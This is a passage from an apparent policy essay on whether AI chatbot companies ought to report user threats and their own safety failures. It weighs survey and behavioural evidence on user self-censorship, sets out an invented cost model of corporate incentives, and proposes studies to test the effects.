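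The survey reports preferences, and it left out anyone already avoiding chatbots out of fear. But if the pattern holds, mandatory referrals would put off the users they are meant to find. Suppose 100 dangerous users would normally write about their plans, and a detector catches 90% of those who do. If publicity about referrals led 40 of them to keep quiet, the detector would catch 54 instead of 90. The chatbot would also have no chance to steer those 40 towards help.

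People can also worry about disclosure and keep using AI. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants feared that the government might see conversations about subjects such as abortion. One worried that an internet address could reveal that a woman asking about abortion was in Texas. All of them used AI for sexual and reproductive health information, so the study doesn't show how many other people such fears had deterred.

 

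Fewer studies observe behaviour. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) recorded ten computer science students using a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as names or addresses, and offered to remove or disguise these details. The students then protected more information, sometimes by editing messages themselves.

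A well-timed notice can probably change what people type. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a privacy panel had made them more cautious, but what people say during a study may not predict what they do alone. The session with the panel also always came second, so practice may explain part of the difference between sessions. Removing a phone number from an email is very different from hiding suicidal thoughts, and the students were handling details that the researchers had supplied, with no threat of being reported.

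A chatbot's manner may encourage users to share despite the prospect of disclosure. Almost all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy during such conversations. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for a father. A company could therefore publish an alarming privacy notice and still draw out secrets with a warm tone. Users who keep confiding after such a notice have not necessarily understood and accepted the risk.

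The best evidence that news of surveillance changes online behaviour comes from outside AI. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. He measured behaviour directly rather than by survey, although other events may have contributed to the fall. Christakis asserts that uncertainty about confidentiality makes chatbot users censor themselves too. Diab predicts in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that if people think anything they write could trigger a police report, they will change some conversations and stop having others. Both are probably right about some users, but nobody has measured how many.

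Incident reports without names may cause much less silence than police referrals. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, each person also judged thirty hypothetical transfers of their ChatGPT conversations. People were more accepting when the company had asked for consent, anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency. So users might tolerate a safety regulator reading excerpts if they had agreed to it and their names had been removed. But these judgments don't show whether people would keep confiding in ChatGPT after a real transfer.

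### The price of looking

Therapists could respond to *Tarasoff* by not asking patients about violence, which would keep them in what Edwards calls "liability-free ignorance". An AI company can stay similarly ignorant by locking itself out of users' chats or never searching its logs.

Suppose a chatbot has stopped showing a crisis hotline number in long conversations, but its maker does not know. In this invented example, the company has a 3% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit if it never looks for the problem. Finding and fixing the problem would cost $1 million. The fix would prevent further deaths, but the search would leave records that families could use in lawsuits over earlier deaths. For simplicity, assume these two effects cancel out, so the chance of losing stays at 3%.

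If the company must also report whatever it finds, an unprotected report brings a $5 million fine and helps families enough to raise the company's chance of losing to 15%. With a use restriction, the regulator can't fine the company over the report and families can't use it in court, though families can still obtain ordinary records such as the logs.

| Rule | Expected cost if the company doesn't look | Expected cost if it looks and repairs |
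|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $3 million | $4 million |
| Duty without protection | $3 million | $21 million |
| Duty with a use restriction | $3 million | $4 million |

Under all three rules, a company has the least to lose by not looking for incidents, because it can't report what it doesn't know. The unprotected duty gives it much more to lose by looking. The use restriction removes that deterrent but gives the company no new reason to look.

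Inspections would raise the expected cost of not looking. If inspectors who sample the logs have a 20% chance of finding the fault, and can fine a company $50 million for failing to look for it, that cost rises to $13 million. Looking would then be much cheaper than not looking if the company's report is protected, but still more expensive if it isn't. Without protection, the fine would have to exceed $90 million to make looking worthwhile.

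The example leaves out conscience and reputation, so it shows only which way each rule pushes.

Companies have the opposite incentive when a report is about a user. Diab expects that a duty to report violent threats would make companies err on the side of reporting. Such a report exposes the user's conduct and protects the company from blame if an attack follows. A company could therefore report too many users and too few of its own failures.

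### Companies that reported themselves

Environmental regulation provides a fairly direct test of whether companies report more when they are protected. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations, and some states went further and granted immunity. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity or had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection. This fits the invented example, in which protection works best when the company also expects someone to check.

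Short and Toffel compared many real facilities, so their evidence is stronger than a survey of managers' intentions. But a count of disclosures doesn't measure how many violations stayed hidden. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed under the scheme tended to be minor. An AI regulator that offered immunity might likewise receive many reports of trivial faults and few of deaths.

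Companies seem to hold back their worst news about cyberattacks too. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosure, but by about 3.6% when outsiders revealed a withheld attack. The researchers concluded that companies withheld the more serious attacks, and estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance it had happened. That estimate depends on a model of how investors think, but it supports the view that companies report when they expect someone to find out.

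Evidence from hospitals and pilots also suggests that the prospect of disclosure discourages reporting. Some hospitals share little because they doubt that courts will uphold their legal privilege, while pilots send NASA more than 10,000 protected reports a month. But neither fact shows how much the same people would have reported without protection.

### Studies that could settle it

A large provider could directly test whether the prospect of disclosure makes users less candid by randomly assigning adults to different privacy terms, stated plainly at the start of a conversation. One group might read that staff can refer threats to the police, another that a safety regulator may see excerpts without names, and a third that nobody at the company can read the chat. The notices would have to be true, so the provider would need to handle each group's conversations differently.

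The same software would count how many users in each group mentioned suicide, violence, illness or crime, inside an enclave if necessary, and release only the totals. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, the study would need about a million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-tenth in that share. That is too many users for a university study, but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

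A fall could mean that people were hiding their thoughts, presenting them as fiction or leaving for another chatbot. The researchers would therefore need to interview some users, including those who had left, and ask whether they had sought help elsewhere. A frightening notice could stop someone from seeking help, so an independent board should be able to end the trial early.

In a cheaper study, Anthropic could compare how often users in Florida and in other states wrote about violent thoughts before and after news of the Florida arrest. National coverage would make a difference between the states harder to detect, and one arrest may affect few people, but the study would measure what users did rather than what they say they would do.

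A rise in companies' incident reports could mean either more honesty or more failures, so counting reports would not be enough. Inspectors would have to find incidents independently by sampling logs, as health inspectors did with patients' charts, and then check how many the companies had reported. There are too few large AI companies for a trial that protects some companies' reports and not others'. A regulator could instead protect reports about randomly chosen kinds of failure for a year, then switch to the other kinds. If companies reported a larger share of the incidents inspectors had found when protection applied, and also searched their logs more often, that would justify protecting reports by law.
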